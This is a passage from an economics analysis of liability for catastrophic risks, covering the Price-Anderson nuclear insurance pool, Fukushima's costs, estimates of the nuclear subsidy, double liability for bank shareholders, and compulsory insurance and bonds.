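The pool holds no money until an accident happens. This avoids the cost of keeping capital ready for a rare disaster, but leaves victims dependent on reactor owners' ability to pay. The NRC can guarantee the premiums and take a claim on a defaulting owner's plant. An accident could also lead regulators to close similar reactors, which would cut the owners' income just as their premiums came due. By May 2012, fourteen months after the Fukushima accident, every reactor in Japan had shut down.

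Congress has promised in *42 U.S.C. § 2210* (reproduced by OpenJurist) to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public in full if the harm exceeds the cap. The law does not specify a funding source. It allows Congress to impose a further tax on reactor owners, so the industry may have to pay more than the cap, but a later Congress would have to vote for the tax or the spending.

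### How fast the money would arrive

An owner pays at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, which limits the pool to about $2.3 billion a year. The cap protects owners from a sudden bill, since a company with twenty reactors would owe up to $494 million a year instead of more than $3 billion at once.

If an accident led to $10 billion of valid claims, the site insurance and the first annual instalment would provide about $2.8 billion, or 28% of the total. Four instalments would bring the amount available to $9.9 billion, and a small fifth payment would cover the rest. Exhausting the pool would take six full instalments and part of a seventh.

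The delay also reduces the premiums' value, as Earth Track, a critic of subsidies, points out. At 5% interest, $158 million paid in annual instalments is worth about $139 million on the day of the accident, even if the first instalment is due at once.

To address the delay, the law requires the NRC to ask Congress for an advance or borrow from the Treasury if the ceiling leaves too little money to pay claims in any year. Later premiums repay the advance with interest. Congress must approve the money either way, so victims could get full payment within months or wait for years.

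A court must also approve a plan for dividing the money before payments exceed 15% of the total, or about $2.4 billion. This lets the court reserve money for people who develop cancer decades later. The Manville asbestos trust had no such check in its early years and spent nearly all its cash on the first claimants.

### Renewal, small reactors and foreign lenders

In March 2024 Congress extended the government's authority to cover new reactors under the Act by forty years, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065. Reactors that already have cover keep it for as long as they operate. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules, but Power Magazine's list of affected parts does not include Part 140, which contains the Price-Anderson requirements.

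The growth of small reactors may change the system more than the renewal did. The law can treat several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts on one site as a single reactor if their combined capacity does not exceed 1,300 megawatts. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, instead of $995.6 million if each reactor counted separately.

Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums. They must carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the federal government covers further harm up to a total of $560 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists several planned reactors of this size, including Oklo's 75-megawatt design. Smaller reactors contain less radioactive material, but because federal cover starts at $74 million or less, many owners are spared paying for harm they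 could have paid for themselves.

Japan had agreed to finance $40 billion of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but in 2026 its state-backed lenders feared that they might be liable for a meltdown. American officials had given only verbal assurances, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Price-Anderson's cover should extend to a lender that a court found responsible, but the lenders evidently wanted a firmer promise.

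### What the system has paid

No American accident has triggered the retrospective premiums. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* reports that the nuclear insurance pools paid a total of about $522 million from 1957 to 2018, including claims on policies the Act did not require.

The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Insurance staff arrived the next day, and by April 2 they had advanced money to 2,400 people. The insurers eventually paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 people for evacuation costs and $92,000 to 636 people for lost wages. In 1981 they settled a lawsuit by paying $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund.

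Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident, roughly 40% of which went on legal and other expenses. The last lawsuits ended in 2003. The insurers handled the evacuation claims quickly, but the accident was a mild test of a system meant for catastrophes, because it released little radiation and the claims came to about half of the $140 million of private cover available at the time.

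### Fukushima and unlimited liability

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. In December 2023 the Japanese government raised its estimate of the total cost to 23.4 trillion yen. About 8 trillion of this was for dismantling the plant. The other 15.4 trillion (about $103 billion at 150 yen to the dollar) was for compensation, decontamination and storing contaminated soil.

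The Japanese figure for Fukushima is more than six times the American total of $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit would rise to $47.8 billion if three reactors at one site released radiation, because each reactor would trigger its own set of premiums, but that is still less than half the Japanese figure. The American Nuclear Society, which supports the Act, puts the Fukushima figure higher still, at more than $200 billion. It expects American accidents to be less costly, but the NRC estimates it cites for off-site damage range from about $6 billion to $57 billion, the top of which is more than three times the cap.

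Japan had no liability cap. A 1961 law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), strictly liable for all the harm. TEPCO had to hold only 120 billion yen of financial security for the site, and its shareholders' equity had been about 2.5 trillion yen the year before the accident. It was therefore judgment-proof for most of the damage. Bankruptcy would have hurt the victims further, because the law ranked about 5 trillion yen of TEPCO's bonds ahead of their claims.

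The state rescued TEPCO instead. From 2011 a new public body gave the company money to pay claims, to be repaid over decades from TEPCO's profits and from contributions by other nuclear operators. Japan thus created something like an insurance pool after the accident, when the other operators could no longer decide whether to run the risk. In 2012 the state bought a majority of TEPCO's voting rights for 1 trillion yen. Existing shareholders lost more than 90% of the value of their shares, but not all of it.

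Unlimited liability did not help either when TEPCO's shareholders sued its managers. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen, a sum no individual could pay. A higher court overturned the order in 2025.

International conventions on nuclear liability generally make the operator strictly liable and require it to hold insurance. The Paris and Brussels conventions, which cover much of western Europe, now provide for about €1.5 billion per accident, though individual countries can require more. Operators must cover at least the first €700 million, and governments provide the rest. The American Nuclear Society converts the €1.5 billion to $1.75 billion, roughly a ninth of the American total.

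The United States belongs to a separate treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. Its members would contribute up to about $57 million towards compensation for an American accident. That would cover almost none of the damage from an accident like Fukushima.

### The size of the subsidy

A liability cap subsidises nuclear power if operators would otherwise have to pay for harm above it. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the value of this protection from what insurers charged to cover smaller losses.

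They assumed that accident damage follows a log-logistic distribution, in which small accidents are common and huge ones are rare but possible. They fitted the curve to two estimates. Insurers' premiums for the first $160 million of damage implied an expected payout of about $280,000 a year per reactor, and the NRC put the yearly chance of an accident costing at least $10 billion at 8 in 10 million. The fitted curve gave a subsidy of $60 million per reactor a year under the original cap, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

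Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that paper, found a mistake in how it read the insurance contracts. An insurer that covers the first $160 million pays that sum even when the total damage is much larger:

expected payout = expected damage from accidents below $160 million + $160 million × chance of a larger accident

Dubin and Rothwell left out the second term, so they had to assume too many accidents to account for the premium, and their curve exaggerated the damage above the cap. The correction cut the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million before 1988 and $2.3 million afterwards.

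Even a subsidy of $2.3 million is hard to reconcile with the NRC's probability. If accidents costing at least $10 billion happen 8 times in 10 million reactor-years, they would have to average at least $2 trillion each to produce that subsidy. Otherwise, accidents costing between $7 billion and $10 billion would have to happen at least once every twenty years among a hundred reactors. A curve fitted to so little information can give enormous weight to accidents nobody has studied.

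The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) used engineering studies instead of premiums to estimate the subsidy. In 2008 the CBO's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimated that an accident causing $500 billion of damage would occur three times in 100 million years, and put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year. Multiplying that damage by that probability gives $15,000. Either figure supports its conclusion that the subsidy is less than 1% of the cost of nuclear power, provided that the probability is right.

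History suggests a much higher probability. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and Fukushima's off-site costs exceeded the present American cap by about $86 billion. Dividing that excess by the reactor-years gives about $4.3 million per reactor a year, without counting the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The table compares these figures, assuming that a large reactor produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

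| Estimate | Liability cap used | Subsidy per reactor per year | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $22 million | 0.28 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million | 0.03 |
| CBO, as published | $10 billion | $600,000 | 0.008 |
| CBO, from its stated inputs | $10 billion | $15,000 | 0.0002 |
| One Fukushima in 20,000 reactor-years | $16.3 billion | $4.3 million | 0.05 |

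The main disagreement is over how often very large accidents happen. Chernobyl and Fukushima put the rate at one per 10,000 reactor-years, while the NRC figure that Dubin and Rothwell used was about one per 1.25 million. Operators argue that American reactors are safer than those two plants were. Two accidents are too few to establish the rate, but they are a reason to distrust estimates that rely entirely on engineering models.

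Anthony Heyes later disowned his own figure. In Regulation (2002), he pointed out that the method assumes insurers know the true odds of an accident, which nobody does. He guessed that the subsidy might be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The top of his range cannot be right, because it would mean that American reactors cause an average of more than $200 billion of uncovered damage a year, more than twice the damage from Fukushima.

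Rothwell, one of the two economists who made the first estimate, concluded in 2002 that the Price-Anderson Act had provided no direct subsidy and protected the public better than ordinary liability, according to a passage quoted in Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*. Suppose an owner has a reactor worth $3 billion and other assets worth $2 billion, and an accident destroys the reactor and does $50 billion of harm to others. Without the Act, victims could collect the $2 billion and $500 million of insurance, compared with $16.3 billion under the Act.

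The owner also gains, because its share of that sum is only $166 million. In return, it must contribute when someone else's reactor has an accident. So the Act can be better for victims than ordinary liability while still shifting costs away from the company that caused the harm.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning in Duke Power

A comparison with ordinary liability also helped the Act survive a constitutional challenge. People living near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina argued that the $560 million cap deprived them of property without due process. A trial court agreed, but in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (June 1978), the Supreme Court reversed the trial court's decision.

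The Court first held that the residents could sue before any accident had happened, because the plants were already affecting them, for instance by warming nearby lakes, and would probably not have been built without the cap. Some justices thought the link between the cap and these effects too speculative and would have dismissed the case without deciding whether the cap was lawful.

The Court reviewed the cap itself under the lenient test it applies to economic laws, asking only whether Congress had acted rationally. It accepted that encouraging private nuclear power was a legitimate aim and that any ceiling would be somewhat arbitrary. The Court also thought victims got a fair substitute for their right to sue without limit. They gained an assured fund, did not have to prove fault, and had Congress's promise to act if the fund ran out. These protections might have been worth more than an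 unlimited claim against a bankrupt utility.

This reasoning depends heavily on a promise that courts cannot easily enforce. It shows that Congress was allowed to choose the cap, which is a lower standard than showing that the cap was a good choice.

The residents also argued that the cap encouraged carelessness. The Court replied that the cap did not weaken the safety requirements for a licence, and that a utility would itself suffer heavy losses in an accident. The accident at Three Mile Island nine months later supported the second point. The clean-up cost nearly $1 billion, about fourteen times what insurers paid to the public, and the owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months.

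The earlier plant formula gives a rough idea of how much the owner's own loss matters. An owner that could lose all of its $5 billion would accept a 0.02% yearly chance of an accident. With the cap, it could lose the $3 billion reactor and $166 million in premiums, and would accept about 0.03%. If it could lose only the $166 million, it would accept 0.6%. The prospect of losing the reactor restores most of the incentive to prevent accidents that the cap removes, but it gives the owner no reason to spend on evacuation plans or other measures that would protect only the neighbours. Insurance on the plant, of which the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion per site, reduces what the owner stands to lose.

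### Do shared premiums make owners police one another?

Retrospective premiums give every owner a stake in the safety of other companies' reactors. Devanney, a writer on nuclear policy, argues that owners realized this after Three Mile Island and so founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to inspect each plant. The argument is also relevant to AI, since some proposals would create a similar pool for AI developers.

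INPO seems to have put real pressure on its members. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe how a poorly run industry transformed its safety practices after the accident. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at an annual closed meeting. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* also credits INPO's practice of dealing with workers, managers and top executives. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from an average of about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

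The premiums are a weak explanation for INPO's creation, though. Owners had been liable for them since the 1970s without setting up an inspection body. In 1979 the premiums were capped at $5 million per reactor, and the other owners paid none after Three Mile Island because the site's insurance covered all the claims.

Owners had far more to fear from the public reaction to another accident than from the premium they would owe under Price-Anderson. A large reactor that sells its electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour earns about $320 million a year. If an accident elsewhere closed it for a year, the owner would lose nearly twice today's maximum premium. Even without Price-Anderson, that threat would have given each owner a stake in the safety of the others' reactors.

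Premiums also give a single owner little reason to inspect other owners' plants. If better safety at another plant saved the pool an expected $1 million, the owner of one reactor would gain about $10,500, so owners need a joint body to make inspections worthwhile. Because every reactor owes the same premium, a careless operator pays no more into the pool than a careful one.

Insurance for damage to the plants themselves has more influence over a plant than the remote prospect of sharing the bill for an accident, because the insurer can refuse cover. A single mutual insurer, owned by the power companies, sells the cover that the NRC requires, and Devanney reports that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

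### Liability and regulation

Government regulation backed this peer pressure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC closed it in March 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for changes, and its top executives left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had shown it could stop the plant from earning money.

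It is difficult to measure how much the cap reduces safety because all large American reactors operate under the same one, so we can't compare them with reactors whose owners have more to lose. The economist Ralph Winter, testifying in a Canadian lawsuit over a similar cap, said that accidents must be more likely when operators are liable for only a few cents of each dollar of damage, but that nobody could say by how much. Liability can still affect safety because regulators leave some decisions to operators.

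Japan's nuclear operators, by contrast, faced unlimited liability. In 2008 a TEPCO study calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike Fukushima Daiichi, but the company put off building defences and its regulator did not force it to act. The Onagawa plant, which belonged to another company, stood on higher ground and shut down safely in 2011, although it was closer to the earthquake. The two companies made different choices under the same liability rule, and a regulator that had insisted on a higher wall could have prevented the Fukushima accident regardless of how much liability TEPCO faced.

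## Double liability of bank shareholders before 1933

When a firm has too little to lose, a government can regulate it more tightly or put more of its owners' money at stake. American law took the second approach with most banks from the Civil War until the 1930s. Thousands of those banks failed under liability rules that differed between neighbouring states, so researchers can compare the rules. Such comparisons are much harder for disasters that happen once in a generation.

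### What a shareholder owed

Under *double liability*, the shareholders of a failed bank lost their investment and could also owe its creditors up to the *par value* of their shares, which was normally the price at which the bank first sold them. Someone who had paid $100 for a share with a par value of $100 could therefore lose $200.

Suppose a bank raised $100,000 by selling 1,000 such shares and took $900,000 in deposits. If bad loans reduce its assets to $870,000, depositors are $30,000 short, and shareholders owe $30 a share. If its assets fall to $750,000, depositors are $150,000 short, but the shareholders owe only $100,000 in total. Depositors then lose $50,000 even if every shareholder pays.

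In 1864, Congress imposed double liability on shareholders of national banks, which the federal government charters. States made their own rules for the banks they chartered. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, count 38 states with double liability or something stricter in 1929. In the others, bank shareholders had ordinary limited liability.

When a national bank failed, the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, decided how much each shareholder owed, and a receiver collected it. Shareholders owed money only on their own shares. In the case behind *United States v. Knox*, the Comptroller charged 70% of par value on $500,000 of stock, and the receiver sued the shareholders for $350,000.

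Courts blocked most of the obvious ways for shareholders to escape double liability. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) describes insiders who "sold" their shares to associates who could not pay, and owners who put a holding company between themselves and the bank. Receivers could pursue the real owners in both cases. Shareholders who also had deposits at the bank could not subtract them from what they owed, and any shareholder who paid late owed interest.

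### How much receivers collected

Double liability protected bank creditors less well than Senator John Sherman, who proposed the rule for national banks, had predicted. He told the Senate that it would make their protection "ample beyond all danger", but depositors lost money in 80% of the 2,699 national bank failures that Tufts and Tufts examined.

Receivers collected $95 million of the $181 million they demanded from shareholders, or 52%. Creditors with $943 million of valid claims got back $593 million, about 63 cents on the dollar. Without the shareholders' money, and ignoring the cost of collecting it, they would have got about 53 cents. Even if every shareholder had paid in full, creditors would have got only about 72 cents, so the limit on what shareholders owed accounted for much of the creditors' loss.

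The share of their demands that receivers collected from shareholders varied widely. In a tenth of the failures they collected less than 18%, and in another tenth more than 85%. They collected 75% overall in Massachusetts and 16% in the District of Columbia. Shareholders were least able to pay when many banks failed at once, because the same slump had often hurt their other investments and businesses.

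These figures leave out banks that closed before they became insolvent. By 1937, 5,907 of the 14,394 national banks ever chartered had gone into voluntary liquidation, which normally meant paying depositors in full. Some researchers credit double liability, since it gave managers who owned shares a strong reason to close the bank while it could still pay depositors. That is plausible, but banks also close because they are unprofitable or because a rival takes over their business, so the count alone doesn't show how many would have stayed open under limited liability.

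### Why it differs from a capital requirement

Regulators now try to make banks safer mainly through *capital requirements*, which make a bank's owners fund a minimum share of its assets. Capital requirements and double liability both increase what shareholders can lose, but capital is already in the bank when losses arrive, while under double liability shareholders pay only after the bank has failed.

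Suppose two banks each have $1 million of assets. The first has $100,000 of capital and limited liability. The second has $50,000 of capital, and its shareholders owe up to another $50,000 if it fails. If each loses $80,000 on its loans, the first bank survives with $20,000 of capital. The second fails with a shortfall of $30,000, which its shareholders must cover. The owners lose $80,000 in both cases, but the second bank has closed, its depositors have to wait for the receiver to pay them, and someone must pay the receiver's costs.

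Shareholders benefit from the delay because they can use the second $50,000 for other things unless the bank fails. The delay also helps researchers study whether liability changes behavior. Banks with more capital fail less often partly because they can absorb larger losses, however carefully they lend. Double liability adds nothing to the bank's own funds, so if it reduces failures among banks with the same capital, the likely reason is that people behave differently.

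### Do protected depositors stop watching?

Before federal deposit insurance, depositors had reason to watch their banks. If they heard of reckless lending, they could withdraw their money, and the threat of withdrawals discouraged recklessness. Double liability weakened that threat because depositors could recover some of their losses from shareholders if the bank failed.

When the example bank's assets fall to $750,000, depositors lose about 17 cents on the dollar under limited liability, but less than 6 cents under double liability if every shareholder pays. Depositors therefore gain much less from spotting trouble early under double liability. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) show in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* that this weaker incentive to monitor banks could in theory offset or even outweigh the greater caution of shareholders.

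Anderson and colleagues tested the theory on banks in New York, where shareholders of state-chartered banks had double liability, and New Jersey, where they had limited liability. All the banks were in the same Federal Reserve district and followed the same rules on capital and reserves. Shareholders of national banks had double liability in both states, so the researchers could use these banks to control for differences between the two economies.

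From 1925 to mid-1929, there was no statistically significant difference between banks with double liability and banks with limited liability in how much cash or capital they held relative to their assets. If anything, banks with double liability held slightly less of both. During the Depression, however, banks with limited liability lost more deposits. The gap was 2.75 percentage points every six months, about as large as the median bank's entire six-month decline in deposits.

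Banks with limited liability also paid higher interest on deposits throughout, and raised their rates by more during the Depression after adjusting for falling prices. They were therefore unlikely to be letting deposits go on purpose. Depositors evidently wanted compensation for the lack of a shareholders' guarantee, and withdrew their money sooner when banks came under strain.

This is good evidence that the guarantee mattered to depositors, but it doesn't show that double liability failed to make banks safer. Cash and capital ratios are poor measures of the quality of a bank's loans. Depositors may also have left banks with limited liability because those banks were weaker.

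### Failures in the Depression

Failure is a better test because it eventually exposes risks that may not appear on a balance sheet. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks from the end of 1928 to February 1933. They matched six limited-liability states to six neighbours with double liability, dividing some states so that each of the eight pairs lay within one Federal Reserve district. They chose pairs whose national banks had failed at similar rates, and compared only banks of similar size.

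A bank counted as distressed if it closed, was acquired by another bank, suspended business temporarily, or had to raise new capital to replace losses. Just under 29% of the banks with double liability were distressed, compared with about 37% of those with limited liability. The gap of 8.4 percentage points means limited liability raised the rate of distress by 29%. If the liability rule made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

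The gap had the same sign in all eight pairs. When Aldunate and colleagues used national banks to adjust for remaining differences between the states, the gap grew to about 10 points but became less certain, with about a 10% probability of arising by chance. Adding all their measures of other state banking rules at once reduced the original gap to 6.3 points. With only twelve states, it is hard to separate the effect of the liability rule from that of other differences between them.

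Much of the gap came from acquisitions, which were 69% more common under limited liability, while permanent closures were 20% more common. In 84% of the acquisitions with usable records, the combined bank wrote down its capital, which suggests that a stronger bank was absorbing the losses of a weaker one, even though an acquisition in a boom can be a sign of success.

Aldunate and colleagues also found no consistent difference in borrowing or cash in 1928, much as Anderson and colleagues had for New York and New Jersey. Yet the banks with limited liability later failed more often. Records of why banks closed point to overdue loans more than to sudden withdrawals. Riskier lending before the crash, or gambles taken after the first losses, would explain this pattern.

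The two studies are compatible. Depositors probably monitored banks with double liability less closely, but in the Depression sample this did not fully offset the extra caution of the banks' owners.

### Why studies of borrowing disagree

Many other studies measure risk by *leverage*, the ratio of a bank's assets to its capital. Their results conflict, partly because double liability can raise or lower leverage. Owners with more to lose may want to borrow less, but lenders who can claim against the owners may be willing to lend more.

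Mitchener and Richardson compared states from 1910 to 1955, a period when some adopted double liability and most later abolished it. After allowing for the leverage of national banks in the same state, they found that state banks with double liability held about 50 cents less in assets for each dollar of capital, a modest reduction given that the average bank in the 1920s held about $7. Double liability may not be the only cause, since many states that abolished the rule made banks join the new deposit insurance scheme or retain more profits at the same time.

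Bodenhorn (2015), in *Double Liability at Early American Banks*, found the opposite for banks in New York and Rhode Island before the Civil War. Their leverage rose by about 25 percentage points after the states adopted the rule. Bodenhorn's explanation is that shareholders' extra liability works like capital that doesn't appear on the balance sheet. If a bank has capital K, shareholders expect a demand for payment with probability ρ, and they would pay a fraction α of it, creditors can treat the bank as if its capital were

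K + ραK

Leverage could then rise by a proportion ρα without making creditors worse off. A rise of 25% would mean that creditors valued each dollar of the shareholders' liability at about 25 cents.

Suppose a bank has $100,000 of capital and $700,000 of assets, and double liability lets it expand its assets to $875,000 with the same capital. Its creditors may be no worse off, because they can claim against the shareholders. But a loss of 11.4% of its assets now makes it insolvent, compared with 14.3% before. A rule that protects creditors can therefore make failure more likely if the bank uses the protection to grow without choosing safer loans.

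The evidence from other measures of risk is mixed. Aldunate and colleagues report that Benjamin Esty studied 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri in the early twentieth century and found that returns were more volatile under limited liability. But Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson found that assets were less volatile under limited liability at about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933.

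Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when trouble was widespread. In state-level figures from 1892 to 1930, states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal years but fewer in crises, particularly in 1930. That conflicts with the later study of the Depression, which deserves more weight because it followed individual banks and matched them by size and region. Statewide averages can reflect where a farm slump or a local panic struck.

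### Whose money was at stake

Double liability can make a bank more careful only if the liable shareholders influence its lending, as many did before the Depression. Every director of a national bank had to own at least $1,000 of its stock at par value, and directors and senior managers often owned much more. Aldunate and colleagues suspect that most of the effect they found came from these insiders.

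Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran tested this more directly in *For Richer, for Poorer*, a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Under the old law, a woman's property passed to her husband when they married, so it was at risk if he had to pay for his bank's failure. States then passed laws that let newly married women keep their property separate. Two bank presidents of the same age in the same state could therefore have different amounts to lose, depending on when they had married.

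Presidents who had married after the change ran riskier banks. They borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and kept renewing loans to customers who might not be able to repay. Their banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that followed the panic of 1873. The effect was larger when the wife was rich, as expected if the family's exposure was the cause. Because the comparison holds the state and its laws constant, it avoids the main weakness of studies that compare states.

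The study found no sign, in one important use of loans, that more cautious bankers denied credit to good businesses. Manufacturers were more likely to adopt steam power, which was expensive to install, in counties with more bank capital, but how much the bank presidents personally had to lose made no difference.

These results suggest concentrating liability on insiders. When the City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878, its shareholders had unlimited liability, and many became insolvent, as many Lloyd's Names did a century later. A law passed the next year made limited liability possible for every bank shareholder, including senior executives. Goodhart and Postel-Vinay (2024), in *The City of Glasgow Bank failure and the case for liability reform*, argue that lawmakers had exaggerated the objections to making insiders liable for more than outsiders, though they add that such a rule is complex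 to design.

### Extra liability by choice

British insurers adopted extra shareholder liability even though no law required it. Their shareholders paid for only part of each share and promised to pay the rest if the company needed it. According to *Why did shareholder liability disappear?* (Turner, 2024), 97% of insurers had such arrangements in 1880, when the average shareholder owed up to another £5.67 for every £1 already paid in. That amount had fallen to £1.39 by 1930, and the practice had disappeared by 1975.

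Extra liability probably declined among insurers because investors wanted a higher return for accepting the risk, which made capital more expensive. Insurers had accepted this cost to reassure policyholders, but had less need to as they merged and grew. Turner and his co-authors found that changes in regulation came too late to explain the decline. The shareholders' promises were not empty either, since those at one large insurer whose records they examined could easily have paid.

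This history weakens the claim that investors will never accept extra liability. But the insurers accepted it because their customers wanted it. The neighbours of a dangerous plant have no such influence, so the law would have to impose extra liability.

### Repeal

The Depression turned opinion against double liability in the United States. Receivers demanded money from people who had inherited a few shares or bought them during the 1920s boom. These shareholders had no say in running the bank and were often already in financial trouble. The rule also discouraged investors from buying new bank shares when banks most needed capital.

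In 1933 Congress exempted newly issued shares in national banks from double liability. A 1935 law let national banks end it on their existing shares from July 1937, after six months' notice, and most prominent ones did so on the first possible day. Most states followed. By 1953 only 25 of almost 5,000 national banks had not given notice, and Congress ended the rule for those too.

Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, and it replaced double liability as depositors' main protection. Congress also required national banks to retain a tenth of their earnings until these reserves equalled the value of their common stock. In effect, banks now built up in advance the extra capital that shareholders had previously had to supply after a failure.

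Macey and Miller (1992), quoted by Aldunate and colleagues, wrote that "the nation took a wrong turn when it abandoned double liability" for government-run deposit insurance. Evidence that limited liability increased bank failures in the Depression supports part of this criticism. If double liability made depositors complacent, insurance that covers them in full would probably make them more so. Canada, which phased out double liability after 1934, offers contrary evidence. According to Central Banking's *Weaker shareholder liability need not mean more risk-taking, Riksbank paper finds*, research by Anna Grodecka and Antonis Kotidis found that weaker shareholder liability there need not have led to more risk-taking, because depositors held their banks to account.

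Double liability had also failed to prevent bank runs, which deposit insurance does well. When a bank failed, depositors had to wait for their money and usually lost some of it, so they still had reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Wilson and Kane (1996), in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, explain both the rule's long survival and its end as sensible contracting between shareholders and creditors. As Mitchener and Richardson describe this view, deposit insurance gave depositors another form of reassurance, so banks had little reason to defend the old rule.

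Congress could have kept double liability alongside deposit insurance. An insurer could have paid depositors at once and then collected from the shareholders, which would have protected depositors and still left shareholders with more to lose if their bank failed.

### Extra liability for a catastrophe

The objection that shareholder liability discourages depositors from monitoring the bank is weaker when applied to industrial accidents. A depositor who hears of reckless lending can move to another bank, but the neighbours of a chemical plant have no similar option, so promising to compensate them would remove little useful monitoring. Lenders would also have as much reason as before to watch the firm if only accident victims could claim against its shareholders.

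The size of the loss is a greater problem. At the median failed national bank, the loans and other assets that examiners classed as worthless came to 82% of its capital, so a second payment equal to its capital was roughly the right size. But an industrial catastrophe can cost many times what the firm's owners have invested.

In the earlier plant example, a firm with $500 million could do $10 billion of harm. If its shareholders stood to lose another $500 million, the firm would spend $2.3 million a year on care instead of $1.6 million. The yearly chance of an accident would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, still ten times the efficient level. If shareholders expected to pay only 52% of the extra sum, the share paid at failed national banks, the chance would fall only to about 0.13%.

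Halving the risk would still cut the combined cost of care and expected harm from $21.6 million to $12.3 million a year. A modern version of double liability could not use par value, though, because many American companies now set it at a fraction of a cent per share. For the owners of this plant to face the full $10 billion, the law would have to make them liable for nineteen times their investment, on top of the investment itself.

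## Compulsory insurance, bonds and insurers as regulators

Even if the law made shareholders liable for nineteen times their investment, victims would have to collect the money after the disaster. A government can instead make a firm prove in advance that someone will be able to pay. It can set a minimum level of assets, make the firm buy liability insurance, or demand a *bond*. A bond is a sum that the firm deposits or a third party guarantees, and the government can claim it if the firm neglects its duties. Many countries require drivers to have insurance, and American oil companies must post bonds towards the cost of sealing their wells.

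### Whom a minimum-asset rule shuts out

A minimum-asset rule keeps out the firms that would take the least care and pay the smallest share of the harm. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the rule also keeps out some firms whose activity is worth having.

Suppose the firm from the earlier examples, which has $500 million in assets, owns a plant worth $30 million a year. The firm takes too little care, so care and expected harm together cost society $21.6 million a year, but the plant still leaves society $8.4 million a year better off. Any requirement to hold more than $500 million in assets would close the plant.

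Shavell shows that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm a firm could cause. A firm with $9.9 billion in assets would take almost the right amount of care against a $10 billion accident, so excluding it would prevent hardly any harm and might close a valuable plant.

Compulsory insurance can let people take part in an activity when a minimum asset requirement would bar them. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm. Two thirds of people would gain $5 from it and the rest would gain $15, so only the second group should take part. Requiring $50 in assets deters people who would gain $5, but it also bars anyone with less than $50 who would gain $15. Full insurance costs $10, so anyone who has $10 and would gain $15 can take part.

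Some people cannot afford the premium for full cover. Someone with $8,000 might value an activity at far more than its $10,000 expected harm and still be unable to insure it fully. Firms face this problem less often because they can borrow against future profits to pay the premium.

### What the insurer can see

The effect of compulsory insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. The table compares four arrangements for the $500 million firm, whose plant could cause $10 billion of harm.

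| Arrangement | Care chosen ($ million a year) | Yearly chance of an accident | Premium ($ million a year) | Firm runs the plant if it is worth more than ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1.6 | 0.2% | 0 | 2.6 |
| Full cover, insurer observes care | 4.6 | 0.01% | 1 | 5.6 |
| Full cover, insurer cannot observe care | 0 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Cover only for harm beyond the firm's own assets, insurer cannot observe care | 1.6 | 0.21% | 19.8 | 22.4 |

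As in the earlier insurance example, a premium that depends on care gives the firm the right incentives.

If the insurer cannot observe care, a fully insured firm gains nothing from being careful. The chance of an accident rises to 1% a year, which raises the fair premium to $100 million. Compulsory insurance still helps if the plant is worth only $3 million a year, because the premium forces it to close. But a plant worth $150 million a year would keep running and have five times as many accidents as it would without insurance.

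The last row follows the rule Shavell found in most of the statutes he examined, under which a firm's insurance cover and its own assets must together reach the required amount. The firm loses its own money first, so it takes nearly as much care as it would without insurance. Paying the premium leaves it with $480 million to lose instead of $500 million, which slightly weakens its incentive. The main benefit is that the firm pays for the risk it creates, so it closes any plant worth less than $22.4 million a year.

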